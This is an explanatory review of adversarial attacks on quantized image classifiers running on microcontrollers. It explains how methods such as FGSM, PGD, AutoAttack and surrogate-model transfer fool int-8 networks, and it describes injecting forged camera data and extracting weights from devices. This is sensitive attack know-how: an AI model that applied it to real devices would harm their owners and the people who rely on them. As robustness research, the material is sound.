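# Adversarial attacks on small machine-learning models running on microcontrollers, and the effect of physical deployment

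## Small classifiers on microcontrollers and how adversarial examples fool them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts pictures, sounds or other readings into a fixed list of classes, and the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known since about 2014 that deep neural networks have this weakness. Early research was on large networks running on powerful computers, but engineers have since learned to run much smaller networks on microcontrollers, the cheap low-power chips inside doorbells, parking monitors, wearable health monitors and industrial sensors. A microcontroller has a processor, kilobytes of working memory and no full operating system. Running trained models on such chips is called TinyML.

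These devices take their input from the world through a sensor. An attacker can fool an internet service by uploading an altered file, but to fool a doorbell, the attacker has to get at its wiring or change the scene in front of its camera. If the attacker changes the scene, the printer, the lighting, the distance and the camera all distort the perturbation (the change the attacker makes) before it reaches the model. Experiments therefore differ in where the perturbation entered and which model the researchers tested, and both matter when judging the danger. Many researchers changed numbers in a file and used no sensor. Others printed a pattern and held it up to a real camera, but ran a network far too large for a microcontroller.

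### From the sensor to the output pin

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, describe the usual hardware. It is a chip of Arm's Cortex-M family or of the open RISC-V design, typically with a single core, flash memory for storage and a small static memory (SRAM) for working data. It lacks the unit that manages virtual memory on larger processors, so it cannot run a Unix-like operating system. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, a survey of threats to these devices, set three microcontroller boards beside a hobbyist's computer and a phone:

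| Device | Working memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 (small computer) | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 (phone) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI (microcontroller) | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W (microcontroller) | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG (microcontroller) | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |

The three boards' clocks are 11 to 20 times slower than the Raspberry Pi's, but their working memory is about 8,000 to 24,000 times smaller, so memory is what limits the model.

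Only models for narrow tasks fit on a microcontroller. One such task is keyword spotting, in which the device listens for a few fixed words. The survey cites measurements of a keyword-spotting network that used 216 KB of a board's 320 KB of SRAM and 687 KB of its 1 MB of flash, which left roughly 100 KB of SRAM and 300 KB of flash for all other software. Another task is person detection, for which researchers use Visual Wake Words, a public dataset of about 115,000 colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, each labelled by whether a person is present. Gesture recognition is a third common task, and Costa and Pinto also list the detection of forest fires and of seizures. Much of the research on attacks also uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words are both part of MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark that more than 30 organisations built to compare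 how fast TinyML hardware runs such tasks. The benchmark uses openly available models and data because those in real products are the companies' intellectual property.

For example, a doorbell might switch on a lamp when a person stands at the door. Its camera measures the light and turns each pixel into three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A few wires carry the numbers to the microcontroller, where a direct memory access circuit copies them into a buffer, a reserved stretch of SRAM, without occupying the processor. The network reads the buffer, computes one layer after another and outputs one score for "person" and one for "no person". The firmware picks the higher score and sets the voltage on an output pin to switch the lamp on or off.

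Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, built this arrangement from three commercial boards and a small camera that delivers at most 30 frames a second. They assume that the device outputs only the winning label, not the scores, which saves computation and reveals less information. Nothing in this basic chain checks where the numbers in the buffer came from, so anyone who can set those numbers can choose what the network classifies.

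### Eight-bit arithmetic

The network on the doorbell is quantized, which means it stores its weights and its activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) as small integers, usually of 8 bits (int-8). A full-precision network uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (float-32). A 96 by 96 image in three colours has 27,648 values, which take up 27 KB as int-8 and 108 KB as float-32. In float-32, the input alone would fill nearly a third of the smallest board's working memory. Huckelberry and colleagues report in their survey that quantization makes the whole model up to four times smaller and at least three times faster.

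*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) lays out a scheme in which the chip does all of its arithmetic on integers. Two constants connect the integers with the real numbers they stand for. The scale S is the size of one integer step, and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for the real number 0. To store a real number x, and to read it back as r, the scheme uses

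q = round(x / S) + Z

r = S · (q − Z)

Suppose the activations of a layer lie between −1.0 and 4.1. An 8-bit integer has 256 values, here −128 to 127, which gives 255 steps, so S = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02. The bottom of the range must map to −128, so Z = −78. The activation 0.513 then becomes round(25.65) − 78 = −52, which converts back to 0.02 × 26 = 0.52, an error of 0.007. For any value inside the range, the error is at most half a step, a bound that *Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) states for the general case. Zero is represented exactly, which the scheme's designers wanted because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros.

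A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. *ZOBNN* (2024) writes the integer version as

q_out = Z_out + M · Σ (q_w − Z_w)(q_in − Z_in), with M = S_w · S_in / S_out

The sum contains only integers, and the chip stores M as a fixed-point number, so this step needs no floating-point arithmetic either. Suppose a neuron covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which gives it 27 inputs. The input scale is 1/255, the weight scale is 0.005, and the output scale and zero point are 0.02 and −78 as before, so M is about 0.00098. If the sum is 30,000, the chip multiplies it by M to get 29.4, rounds that to 29, adds the zero point and stores −49, which represents 0.58.

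Any sum between about 29,070 and 30,090 would have given the same output. A graph of the output against the sum is a staircase. Huckelberry and colleagues point out in *Breaking TinyML* that the slope of a staircase is zero on every step and undefined at every edge, while the most powerful attacks work by following a slope. This is one source of gradient masking, in which a model has no slope that attacks can use but can still be fooled.

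### The attacker's objective, and two ways to reach it

Write x for the input, y for its correct class, f(x) for the class the model chooses, and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants δ to stay small, and the usual rule is that no single value may change by more than a limit ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Mathematicians call this a bound on the L∞ norm of δ. An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer, and a targeted attack for one particular wrong answer t:

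Untargeted: find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

Targeted: find δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent for a person detector, since there is only one wrong answer. With ten classes, every successful targeted attack would also count as a successful untargeted one, but an untargeted attack can succeed without producing the target class, so success rates for the two kinds are not comparable.

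Neither condition gives the attacker a direction to search in, because f jumps from one class to another without warning. So the attacker borrows the loss function J(θ, x, y), the measure of error that training brings down by adjusting the weights θ. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input:

Untargeted: choose δ to maximise J(θ, x + δ, y)

Targeted: choose δ to minimise J(θ, x + δ, t)

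Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the input through the network and computes the loss for the correct class. Backpropagation, which finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight during training, then finds the slope with respect to each input value. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, which is +1 where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and −1 where a darker pixel would. The attacker multiplies these signs by ε and adds them to the image, changing every value by the full amount allowed, then clips any values outside the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the slope of J(θ, x, t) and subtracts ε times its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single such perturbation,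 too small to see, changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a larger ε makes success more likely but the change easier to see.

FGSM looks at the slope once, at the starting point, and then moves as far as it may. In a network that bends a lot the slope may have turned before the end of that move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps:

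1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the slope at the current point and move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: set any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and any value outside the valid range back inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, step k is

xₖ₊₁ = Project(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)))

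With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, PGD moves a pixel of brightness 100 (on the scale from 0 to 255) to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where it stays, if the slope keeps its sign. FGSM would have moved it to 108 in one step. If the slope changes sign after the second step, PGD moves the pixel back, whereas FGSM would have overshot. The word "descent" in PGD's name fits only the targeted version, since the untargeted version climbs. PGD needs one slope calculation per step, but the attacker does this work beforehand on an ordinary computer, so the microcontroller's limited computing power doesn't hinder the attack. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues use both methods with ε = 8/255, which they describe as the standard for such tests.

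Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on an int-8 network, because rounding makes its output change in steps and leaves no usable gradient. The attacker instead computes the perturbation on a full-precision version or an imitation of the network, and relies on the perturbation to transfer, meaning that it also fools the model on the chip.

### Why many small changes add up

It is not obvious that a change of 8 in 255 should matter at all. The best-known explanation comes from the same work by Goodfellow and colleagues, and Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, restate it compactly. Suppose the model is linear, so that its score is a weighted sum wᵀx of the input values. The perturbation then changes the score by wᵀδ. Under the limit ε, the largest increase comes from δ = ε · sign(w), which pushes each value up where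 its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term now has the same sign, and the total shift is

ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of input values. Let m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- A 32 × 32 × 3 input has n = 3,072 values, and the score can shift by about 0.96.
- A 96 × 96 × 3 input has n = 27,648 values, and the score can shift by about 8.7.

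Suppose the usual S-shaped logistic function converts the score into a probability. A score of 5 for "person" then means 99.3% confidence, and lowering the score by 8.7 reduces the confidence to about 2.5%. On the smaller input, a shift of 0.96 would reverse only a low-confidence answer, such as one with a score of 0.5.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would be ε · m · √n, which is 0.017 for the small image and 0.052 for the large one. The attacker's perturbation produces a shift 55 times as large for the small image and 166 times as large for the large one, although it changes no pixel by more. This is why a camera's ordinary noise, which can be just as strong, rarely fools a classifier that a deliberate perturbation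 fools easily.

This linear picture is a simplification, because a deep network has no fixed list of weights connecting the pixels to the score. The slope of the score with respect to each pixel takes the place of a weight, and it differs from one image to the next. The average size of these slopes may not stay at 0.01 as the input grows, so the ninefold difference between the two results may not hold for real models. A network also may not behave linearly over the distance an attack covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test in which ordinary inputs and their FGSM versions lay in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear argument still explains why the signs matter and why many small changes can add up to a large one, but it cannot predict how often an attack on a given network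 will succeed.

The perturbation remains after the image is stored as 8-bit values. A camera pixel has 255 steps between black and white, so one step is 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1, and ε = 8/255 is eight steps. A pixel that FGSM moves from 100 to 108 is still 108 after rounding. Rounding removes only changes of less than half a step, such as from 100 to 100.4.

The network rounds again internally, which can remove the effect of a small input change but not always a large one. Suppose the neuron with the sum of 30,000 has integer weights with an average size of 20. If one pixel value rises by one step, the sum changes by about 20, which is far too little to change the rounded output, so it stays at 29 steps above its zero point. If an attacker moves all 27 inputs by eight steps, each in the worst direction, the sum rises by 27 × 8 × 20 = 4,320 and the output rises to 34. Experiments are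 needed to determine how those five extra steps affect the later layers.

### What the attacker knows and where the perturbation enters

FGSM and PGD need the weights, or a good imitation of them. Attackers with less information need other methods, so studies state what they assume. Costa and Pinto distinguish three cases:

- White-box: the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and for a quantized network the scales and zero points as well.
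- Score-based: the attacker can submit inputs and read the score for each class. Costa and Pinto call this gray-box.
- Label-only: the attacker sees just the final answer, which they call black-box.

In all three cases they assume the attacker knows that the network is quantized, which is a safe guess for any microcontroller. The doorbell is closest to the label-only case, because an attacker sees only whether its pin is high or low. But a white-box attack is also plausible if the attacker has the device in hand. Huckelberry and colleagues describe in their survey how an attacker can copy a chip's entire memory through a debugging port that the manufacturer forgot to lock. They also cite an experiment by Batina and colleagues, who reconstructed the layers and weights of networks on two microcontrollers from the electromagnetic signals the chips gave off while computing.

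Attacks differ in how the attacker can access the model's input, as well as in how much the attacker knows about the model. A digital attack changes the input directly, without going through a sensor. The researcher loads an image file, adds δ and runs the network, often on a desktop computer. Costa and Pinto use digital attacks and say that these dominate the literature.

Direct injection is a digital attack in which attackers bypass the sensor on a device they physically hold and feed false data into the wires between the sensor and the chip. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues programmed a second microcontroller to imitate the camera's interface, sent altered images down the wires and read the model's answer from the output pins. Because this test uses the real chip and its int-8 arithmetic, it is better evidence about deployed devices than a desktop simulation. Still, the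 perturbation reaches the buffer exactly as the attacker computed it, without passing through a lens. Huckelberry and colleagues motivate their work with physical attacks, such as a sticker that hides a car from a parking monitor and a clothing pattern that defeats a security camera, but their experiments inject the altered pixels directly.

In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene, sound or signal that the device's sensor measures. Against a camera, the attacker can influence pixel values only indirectly, through ink, paper and light, and the result varies between frames with distance and angle. A change of eight steps per pixel is hard to produce this way, so many physical attacks drop the limit ε and use a patch, a visible printed pattern confined to one area. The attacker does not have to open the device, and one print can work on every device that passes it.

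### A devastating attack with a medium score

In the 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues call adversarial examples potentially devastating where small models serve health care or autonomous vehicles, because a patient might receive a wrong diagnosis or a car might miss a road sign and crash. They cite no case of such a misdiagnosis. They also call the attacks "often very difficult to execute in physical environments" because model architectures differ, distances, angles and backgrounds change, and sensors are imperfect. Their source for these difficulties is the same experiment with altered road signs that they use as an example of a successful attack.

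They then compress the danger into a number, 4.2 out of 10, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate flaws in computer systems. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain how version 3 of the system works. An analyst picks a value for each of eight inputs, a table converts the values into weights, and an equation combines them. The survey chose as follows:

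| Input | Question it answers | Value chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Physical | 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does the attack need preparation or special knowledge? | High | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account on the system? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must a user do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the damage spread beyond the component's own security authority? | Unchanged | – |
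| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks? | None | 0 |
| Integrity | How far does the attack corrupt the system's data or output? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far does the system stop working? | None | 0 |

The equation adds a score for ease of attack to a score for harm. Ease is 8.22 × 0.2 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.52. When only one of the last three inputs is above zero, harm is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. The total is 4.12, which is rounded up to 4.2 under the rules and falls in the medium range of 4.0 to 6.9.

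CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, a reference page from a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the value "Physical" as an attack that requires someone to touch or manipulate the vulnerable system. That fits direct injection but not a sticker on a road sign, whose maker never comes near the car. The other values describe access through software or a network, and none of them describes light that falls on a lens. Even with "Network", the most remote value, the same equation gives 5.9, which is still medium. The rating of high complexity matters more once the attacker can stay at a distance, because network access with low complexity would give 7.5, which counts as high. The medium rating therefore depends a good deal on how difficult physical attacks really are, and experiments can test that.

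The score has other limitations. Mell and colleagues report that no published reasoning explains the constants in the equation; its makers fitted it to the severity levels that experts had assigned to a set of real vulnerabilities. Huckelberry and colleagues give the same 4.2 to stealing a model through its power consumption and to planting a backdoor during training, because the equation gives equal weight to a total loss of secrecy and a total loss of integrity. The survey reports only the base score, which doesn't account for where the device is used; CVSS has a separate "environmental" score for that. A doorbell and a heart monitor therefore both get 4.2, though a wrong answer from the heart monitor could be fatal.

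## Ten attacks tested on quantized networks for Arm microcontrollers

Rounding inside an int-8 network absorbs some small changes to the input, so it might protect the network against adversarial examples. Costa and Pinto tested this with ten attacks on three image classifiers built for Arm Cortex-M chips. The results varied widely by attack. One int-8 network classified 87.5% of images correctly under one attack, the same as with no attack, but only 5.6% under another.

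### Three models at three precisions

One model, ResNet-8, sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The other two use a compact design named DS-CNN. One detects people in images from Visual Wake Words, and the other distinguishes four diseases of coffee plants in a set of 1,747 photographs. Each model has a float-32 original, called the parent, and two converted versions, int-16 and int-8. TensorFlow Lite Micro, the software that runs these networks on the chip, supports only these two integer widths. Conversion barely reduced accuracy. From float-32 to int-8, accuracy fell from 88.30% to 87.50% for the CIFAR-10 model and from 91.30% to 91.00% for the person detector, and it stayed at 97.00% for the coffee model.

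All the attacks were untargeted and digital. Two researchers ran the experiments independently on identical microcontroller boards. They measured the size of each perturbation and the adversarial accuracy, which is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

Costa and Pinto planned to make every attack strong enough to push the float-32 model's accuracy below random guessing, and to reuse the same settings on the integer versions. Several attacks were too weak to do this. One left the float-32 coffee model at 92.00% accuracy, and two others left the float-32 person detector at 91.30%, its accuracy without any attack. If an attack also fails against the float-32 model, its failure against the int-8 version is not evidence that quantization protects the model.

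### Attacks without an exact slope

Rounding leaves FGSM and PGD without a usable gradient, and Costa and Pinto describe another obstacle specific to TensorFlow Lite Micro. The framework splits the bits of a number between a whole part and a fractional part, and the split differs between the inputs, outputs and weights of a single layer. To calculate a gradient, the attacker must first convert them all to a common format such as float-32. This produces a full-precision network, and a perturbation computed on it must then transfer to the quantized network on the chip.

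Researchers who train quantized networks have a way around the problem, the straight-through estimator. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give its formula for a weight w that the network rounds to w_b, which is either −1 or 1:

∂C/∂w ≈ ∂C/∂w_b if |w| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

Here C is the training loss. The network rounds when it computes its answer, but the slope calculation leaves out the rounding. Costa and Pinto write that networks converted for TensorFlow Lite Micro lack this feature. An attacker who knows the scales and zero points could presumably simulate the int-8 network and use the estimator there, but they did not try this. They ran their six white-box attacks on the float-32 parents and transferred the results to the integer networks, and ran only the score-based and label-only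 attacks directly on the integer networks.

Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) is score-based and estimates slopes by trial. If g is the quantity that the attacker wants to lower, ZOO nudges one input value i up and down by a small amount h and compares:

slope for value i ≈ (g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. One complete set of slopes for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, and ZOO saves effort by working on randomly chosen values.

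Square Attack is also score-based and needs no gradients. It adds a square of altered pixels at a random place and keeps it only if the model's error rises. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and the search stops at the first wrong answer. One version limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any value. Costa and Pinto set that limit at 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and allowed 1,000 tries. The other version limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

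Boundary Attack uses only the labels the model outputs. It starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original picture in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The steps follow the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's label changes, and end at an image that resembles the original but is still misclassified.

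GeoDA, the other label-only attack, finds a point on that boundary by binary search between an image with the right label and one with a wrong label. The boundary is nearly flat close to that point, so GeoDA treats it as a plane. It queries the model around the point to work out the direction perpendicular to the plane, then moves the original image in that direction until the label changes.

### Gradient masking

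The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the last column, Costa and Pinto computed the perturbation on the float-32 parent and then gave the altered image to the int-8 network.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Direct, float-32 | Direct, int-8 | Transferred to int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | scores | 24.70% | 87.50% | 39.60% |
| Square-L2 | scores | 47.30% | 67.80% | 56.30% |
| Square-L∞ | scores | 6.10% | 82.30% | 29.90% |
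| Boundary | label | 7.70% | 6.50% | 69.70% |
| GeoDA | label | 11.00% | 13.00% | 66.20% |

Out of 1,000 test images, the int-8 network classifies 875 correctly without an attack and 823 when Square-L∞ runs on it directly. The int-8 network classifies only 299 correctly when the attacker runs Square-L∞ on the float-32 parent, with the same limit on the perturbation, and transfers the resulting images. So the int-8 network is easy to fool, and the direct attack fails because the int-8 scores give it too little information. All three score-based attacks worked better by transfer than directly on all three datasets.

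Rounding in the reported scores can make ZOO's slope estimates wrong. Suppose the int-8 network reports its scores in steps of 1/256, about 0.004, and the true slope for some pixel is 0.02. With h = 0.001, a quarter of a pixel step, both nudged images round back to the original and the estimated slope is zero. With h = 0.004, the pixel moves one step each way, but the true score differs by only 0.00016 between the two images. About 24 times out of 25, the reported score stays the same and the estimate is again zero. Otherwise, the reported score changes by a whole step and the estimate is 0.49, about 24 times too high. Costa and Pinto describe these two failures as gradients that vanish or explode. Square Attack has a similar problem, because a square that lowers the model's confidence from 99.9% to 99.7% leaves the reported score unchanged and is discarded.

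To measure the effect, Costa and Pinto estimated the slopes of the three CIFAR-10 models by the same nudging method. The share of slopes that were zero, and therefore unusable, was 70.20% in float-32, 72.68% in int-16 and 88.18% in int-8. Bernhard and colleagues had already traced the problem to rounding activations; it did not appear in networks that rounded only their weights.

Quantization hardly weakened label-only attacks. Boundary Attack reduced the int-8 network's accuracy to 6.50%, slightly lower than the float-32 network's. Against int-8, attackers who saw only labels therefore did far better than those who saw scores and searched by following changes in them. Huckelberry and colleagues report in *Breaking TinyML* that label-only attacks need thousands of queries per image.

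### Quantization shift

Rounding the input removes changes of less than half a pixel step, but it can also enlarge a perturbation. A change of 0.6 of a step becomes a full step, two thirds more than the attacker added. Costa and Pinto call this quantization shift and see it in the results for PGD. As the perturbation grew, the accuracy of the float-32 and int-16 versions of the CIFAR-10 and coffee models declined smoothly along the same curve. The accuracy of the int-8 versions held steady up to a threshold and then dropped in stages.

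The other white-box attacks show how much depends on the size of the perturbation. Several of them look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool treats the nearest decision boundary as flat, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), in its L2 version, solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · F(x + δ), where F(x′) = max(Z_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the raw score for class i, y is the correct class, and c sets the weight given to fooling the model relative to keeping δ small. With κ = 0, the value Bernhard and colleagues used, F reaches its minimum once another class's score equals the correct class's, and from then on the search only shrinks δ. EAD is a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. JSMA changes the most influential input values one after another.

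AutoAttack mainly tries to make the model's error as large as possible within a fixed limit on how much the image can change. It combines four attacks, including Square Attack and two self-adjusting versions of PGD that work this way. Costa and Pinto set the limit at 0.004 for CIFAR-10, about one step in pixel value.

The next table gives the adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each attack, which Costa and Pinto computed on the float-32 model. The second column, calculated from their measurements, is the total change divided by the number of altered values.

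| Attack | Average change, in 8-bit pixel steps | float-32 | int-16 | int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.2 | 0.00% | 36.70% | 68.70% |
| C&W-L2 | 0.2 | 0.00% | 34.20% | 75.70% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.60% | 46.10% | 78.40% |
| JSMA | 0.5 | 0.00% | 22.40% | 34.00% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.10% | 8.00% | 9.80% |
| C&W-L∞ | 1.1 | 0.00% | 0.30% | 5.60% |

DeepFool changed input values by about a quarter of a quantization step on average, so conversion to 8 bits removed much of its perturbation before the image reached the network. AutoAttack and C&W-L∞ changed values by about a whole step, which survives rounding, and they worked almost as well on int-8 networks as on float-32 networks.

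Input rounding can't be the whole explanation, though. The steps of an int-16 input are about 256 times finer and erase practically nothing, yet the int-16 network's accuracy under DeepFool still recovered from 6.60% to 46.10%. DeepFool looks for the smallest possible change, so it stops as soon as it crosses the float-32 model's decision boundary. Conversion moves that boundary slightly, which probably puts many of the images back on the correct side. This would also explain why GeoDA transferred badly. It altered values by almost four steps on average, but it also stops near the boundary, and it left the int-16 and int-8 networks with practically the same accuracy, 66.30% and 66.20%.

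### Is transfer generally poor?

An attacker who has the float-32 parent can defeat all three int-8 models almost completely, with changes of a step or two per value on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words. C&W-L∞ cut accuracy to 3.30% on both the int-8 person detector and the int-8 coffee model, and AutoAttack cut it to 2.20% and 9.50% respectively. Costa and Pinto conclude that adversarial examples computed on full-precision networks transfer poorly to quantized ones. Most of the attacks they tested did lose much of their force at int-8, but the conclusion is misleading about security because an attacker can choose the attacks that transfer best. Costa and Pinto partly concede this. They write that transfer depends heavily on the combination of attack and model, and they single out C&W-L∞ and AutoAttack as the white-box attacks that transferred well at every precision.

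AutoAttack's result also shows that the direct test with Square Attack greatly overstated the int-8 network's robustness. AutoAttack's perturbations change no value by more than 0.004, so they also satisfy Square Attack's looser limit of 0.015. Since they reduce the network's accuracy to 9.80%, its true accuracy under the looser limit cannot be higher than about 9.80%. The direct test measured 82.30%, which is more than 70 percentage points too high.

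This requires the attacker to have the float-32 parent model. A microcontroller stores only the int-8 version, and the parent normally stays with the manufacturer. But if the manufacturer started from a published model, anyone may be able to download the parent. An attacker can also train an imitation by querying the device.

### Gradient misalignment

Costa and Pinto offer another explanation for poor transfer, taken from Bernhard and colleagues. Rounding can turn different weights into the same integer, so the slopes of the float-32 network may point in different directions from those of its int-8 version. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the slopes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The integer networks have no exact slopes, so Costa and Pinto first converted these networks back to float-32. The similarity between the original float-32 network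 and either integer version was 0.99 for the coffee model, but 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words.

These measurements fit the attack results badly. PGD and AutoAttack both use the float-32 slopes, so they should have barely affected the int-16 CIFAR-10 model, whose slopes were measured at right angles to those of its parent. Yet PGD reduced the accuracy of both models along the same curve, and AutoAttack left the int-16 model with 8.00%. The slopes of the coffee model line up almost perfectly, but C&W-L2 left its int-8 version with 46.20% after reducing the parent to zero. Alignment of the slopes was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer in these tests, so misalignment explains little of the difference between attacks. The value of exactly zero for int-16 might even come from the way the slopes were calculated, since the model's weights are nearly the same as those of the parent.

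### Distance to the decision boundary

Costa and Pinto argue that quantization moves the average image farther from the decision boundary, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation. Their evidence is that label-only attacks succeeded about equally often at every precision but made larger changes at lower precision. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack's average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.19 in float-32, 0.21 in int-16 and 1.38 in int-8. On the coffee model it grew from 7.15 to 25.56. They also cite Gorsline and colleagues (2021), who proved for a simplified geometric model that the average distance increases as the weights become less precise.

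But the perturbation an attack finds may not be the smallest one that works. On the float-32 CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed an average L2 norm of 0.08, less than half of what Boundary Attack needed, while GeoDA needed 0.77. Changing all 3,072 values by one pixel step gives an L2 norm of 0.22, and AutoAttack perturbations of that size or less left the int-8 network with 9.80% accuracy. The int-8 network's decision boundary is therefore at most about 0.22 away for most images. Quantization may have moved the boundary somewhat, but most of the jump to 1.38 must come from Boundary Attack searching less efficiently on a rounded network.

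The larger perturbation is a modest disadvantage for an attacker limited to label-only attacks. Changing every value by the customary limit of 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. Boundary Attack's average L2 norm on int-8 was still smaller, although its largest single change was about 20 steps.

### Earlier findings and a test from 2026

Bernhard and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in 2019 on different networks. They quantized networks to between one and four bits during training, then attacked them with FGSM, a multi-step version of it, C&W, ZOO and SPSA, another attack that estimates slopes from queries. They found no robust protection and severe gradient masking. Attacks transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks, and between networks of different bit widths. They also warned about an earlier claim that networks with only two possible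 weight values resist attack. Its only evidence came from MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and the network rounded at random, which disrupts attacks that follow slopes without making the network any harder to fool.

Costa and Pinto describe other studies that contradict each other. Lin and colleagues (2019) found quantized networks more vulnerable than full-precision ones, while Duncan and colleagues (2020) found them more robust. Quantization shift can produce either result, because rounding removes small perturbations and enlarges some bigger ones. Gorsline and colleagues used the term "critical attack strength" for the strength at which the quantized and full-precision networks are equally accurate under attack. Using fewer bits does not reliably improve robustness. Song and colleagues (2020) found that below five bits, adversarially trained networks became more vulnerable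 than their full-precision equivalents.

*Breaking TinyML* tests int-8 more recently and compares the two precisions more fairly. Costa and Pinto computed their transferred perturbations on the float-32 network, so the attacks were tailored to float-32 but not to int-8. Some of int-8's apparent advantage would arise between any two slightly different networks. Huckelberry and colleagues computed perturbations on a third network, an imitation of the target, and applied them to both versions. With a limit of 8/255, PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38.00% for int-8 and 40.20% for float-32, and FGSM reduced it to 50.00% and 51.10%. On Visual Wake Words, the two versions differed by about two points at most, and each was more accurate under one of the two attacks.

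Huckelberry and colleagues say that this contradicts Costa and Pinto's finding of poor transfer. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because Huckelberry and colleagues allowed eight steps per pixel value, and Costa and Pinto's own results show that one step can be enough to survive rounding. The results differ more in how much damage the attacks did. AutoAttack, computed on the real float-32 parent, left 9.80% accuracy with one step per value, whereas PGD, computed on an imitation, left 38.00% with eight. Withholding the float-32 model therefore seems to have protected the chip more than the 8-bit arithmetic did.

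A 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues described quantized models as about as robust as full-precision ones, which fits the evidence better than the claim that int-8 models are generally safer. Quantization stops attacks that rely directly on the int-8 network's output scores, and it weakens perturbations smaller than a pixel step. It also makes attacks harder for someone who sees only the predicted labels, but it does little against a full-sized perturbation computed on a good full-precision model. A developer who tests only the finished int-8 network with a score-based attack could therefore measure 82.30% robust accuracy and ship a model whose true robust accuracy is below 10%.

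## Attacking a microcontroller through a copied model

An attacker can't get usable gradients from the int-8 network on a chip, and the manufacturer normally keeps the float-32 model it was made from. In *Breaking TinyML*, accepted by *IEEE Micro* in 2026, Huckelberry and colleagues instead trained a surrogate, a float-32 model that imitates the target, on the device's outputs for 50,000 images. They computed perturbations on the surrogate and sent the altered images to the device. This cut the accuracy of a ten-class classifier by more than half but reduced a person detector's accuracy much less.

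### Copying a classifier from its answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports using surrogate models to attack handwritten-digit classifiers that Amazon and Google hosted online. With surrogates trained on 800 queries, the attacks succeeded 96.19% of the time against Amazon's classifier and 88.94% against Google's. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that a surrogate is useful because the attacker trains it locally and therefore knows all its parameters, so any white-box attack will run on it.

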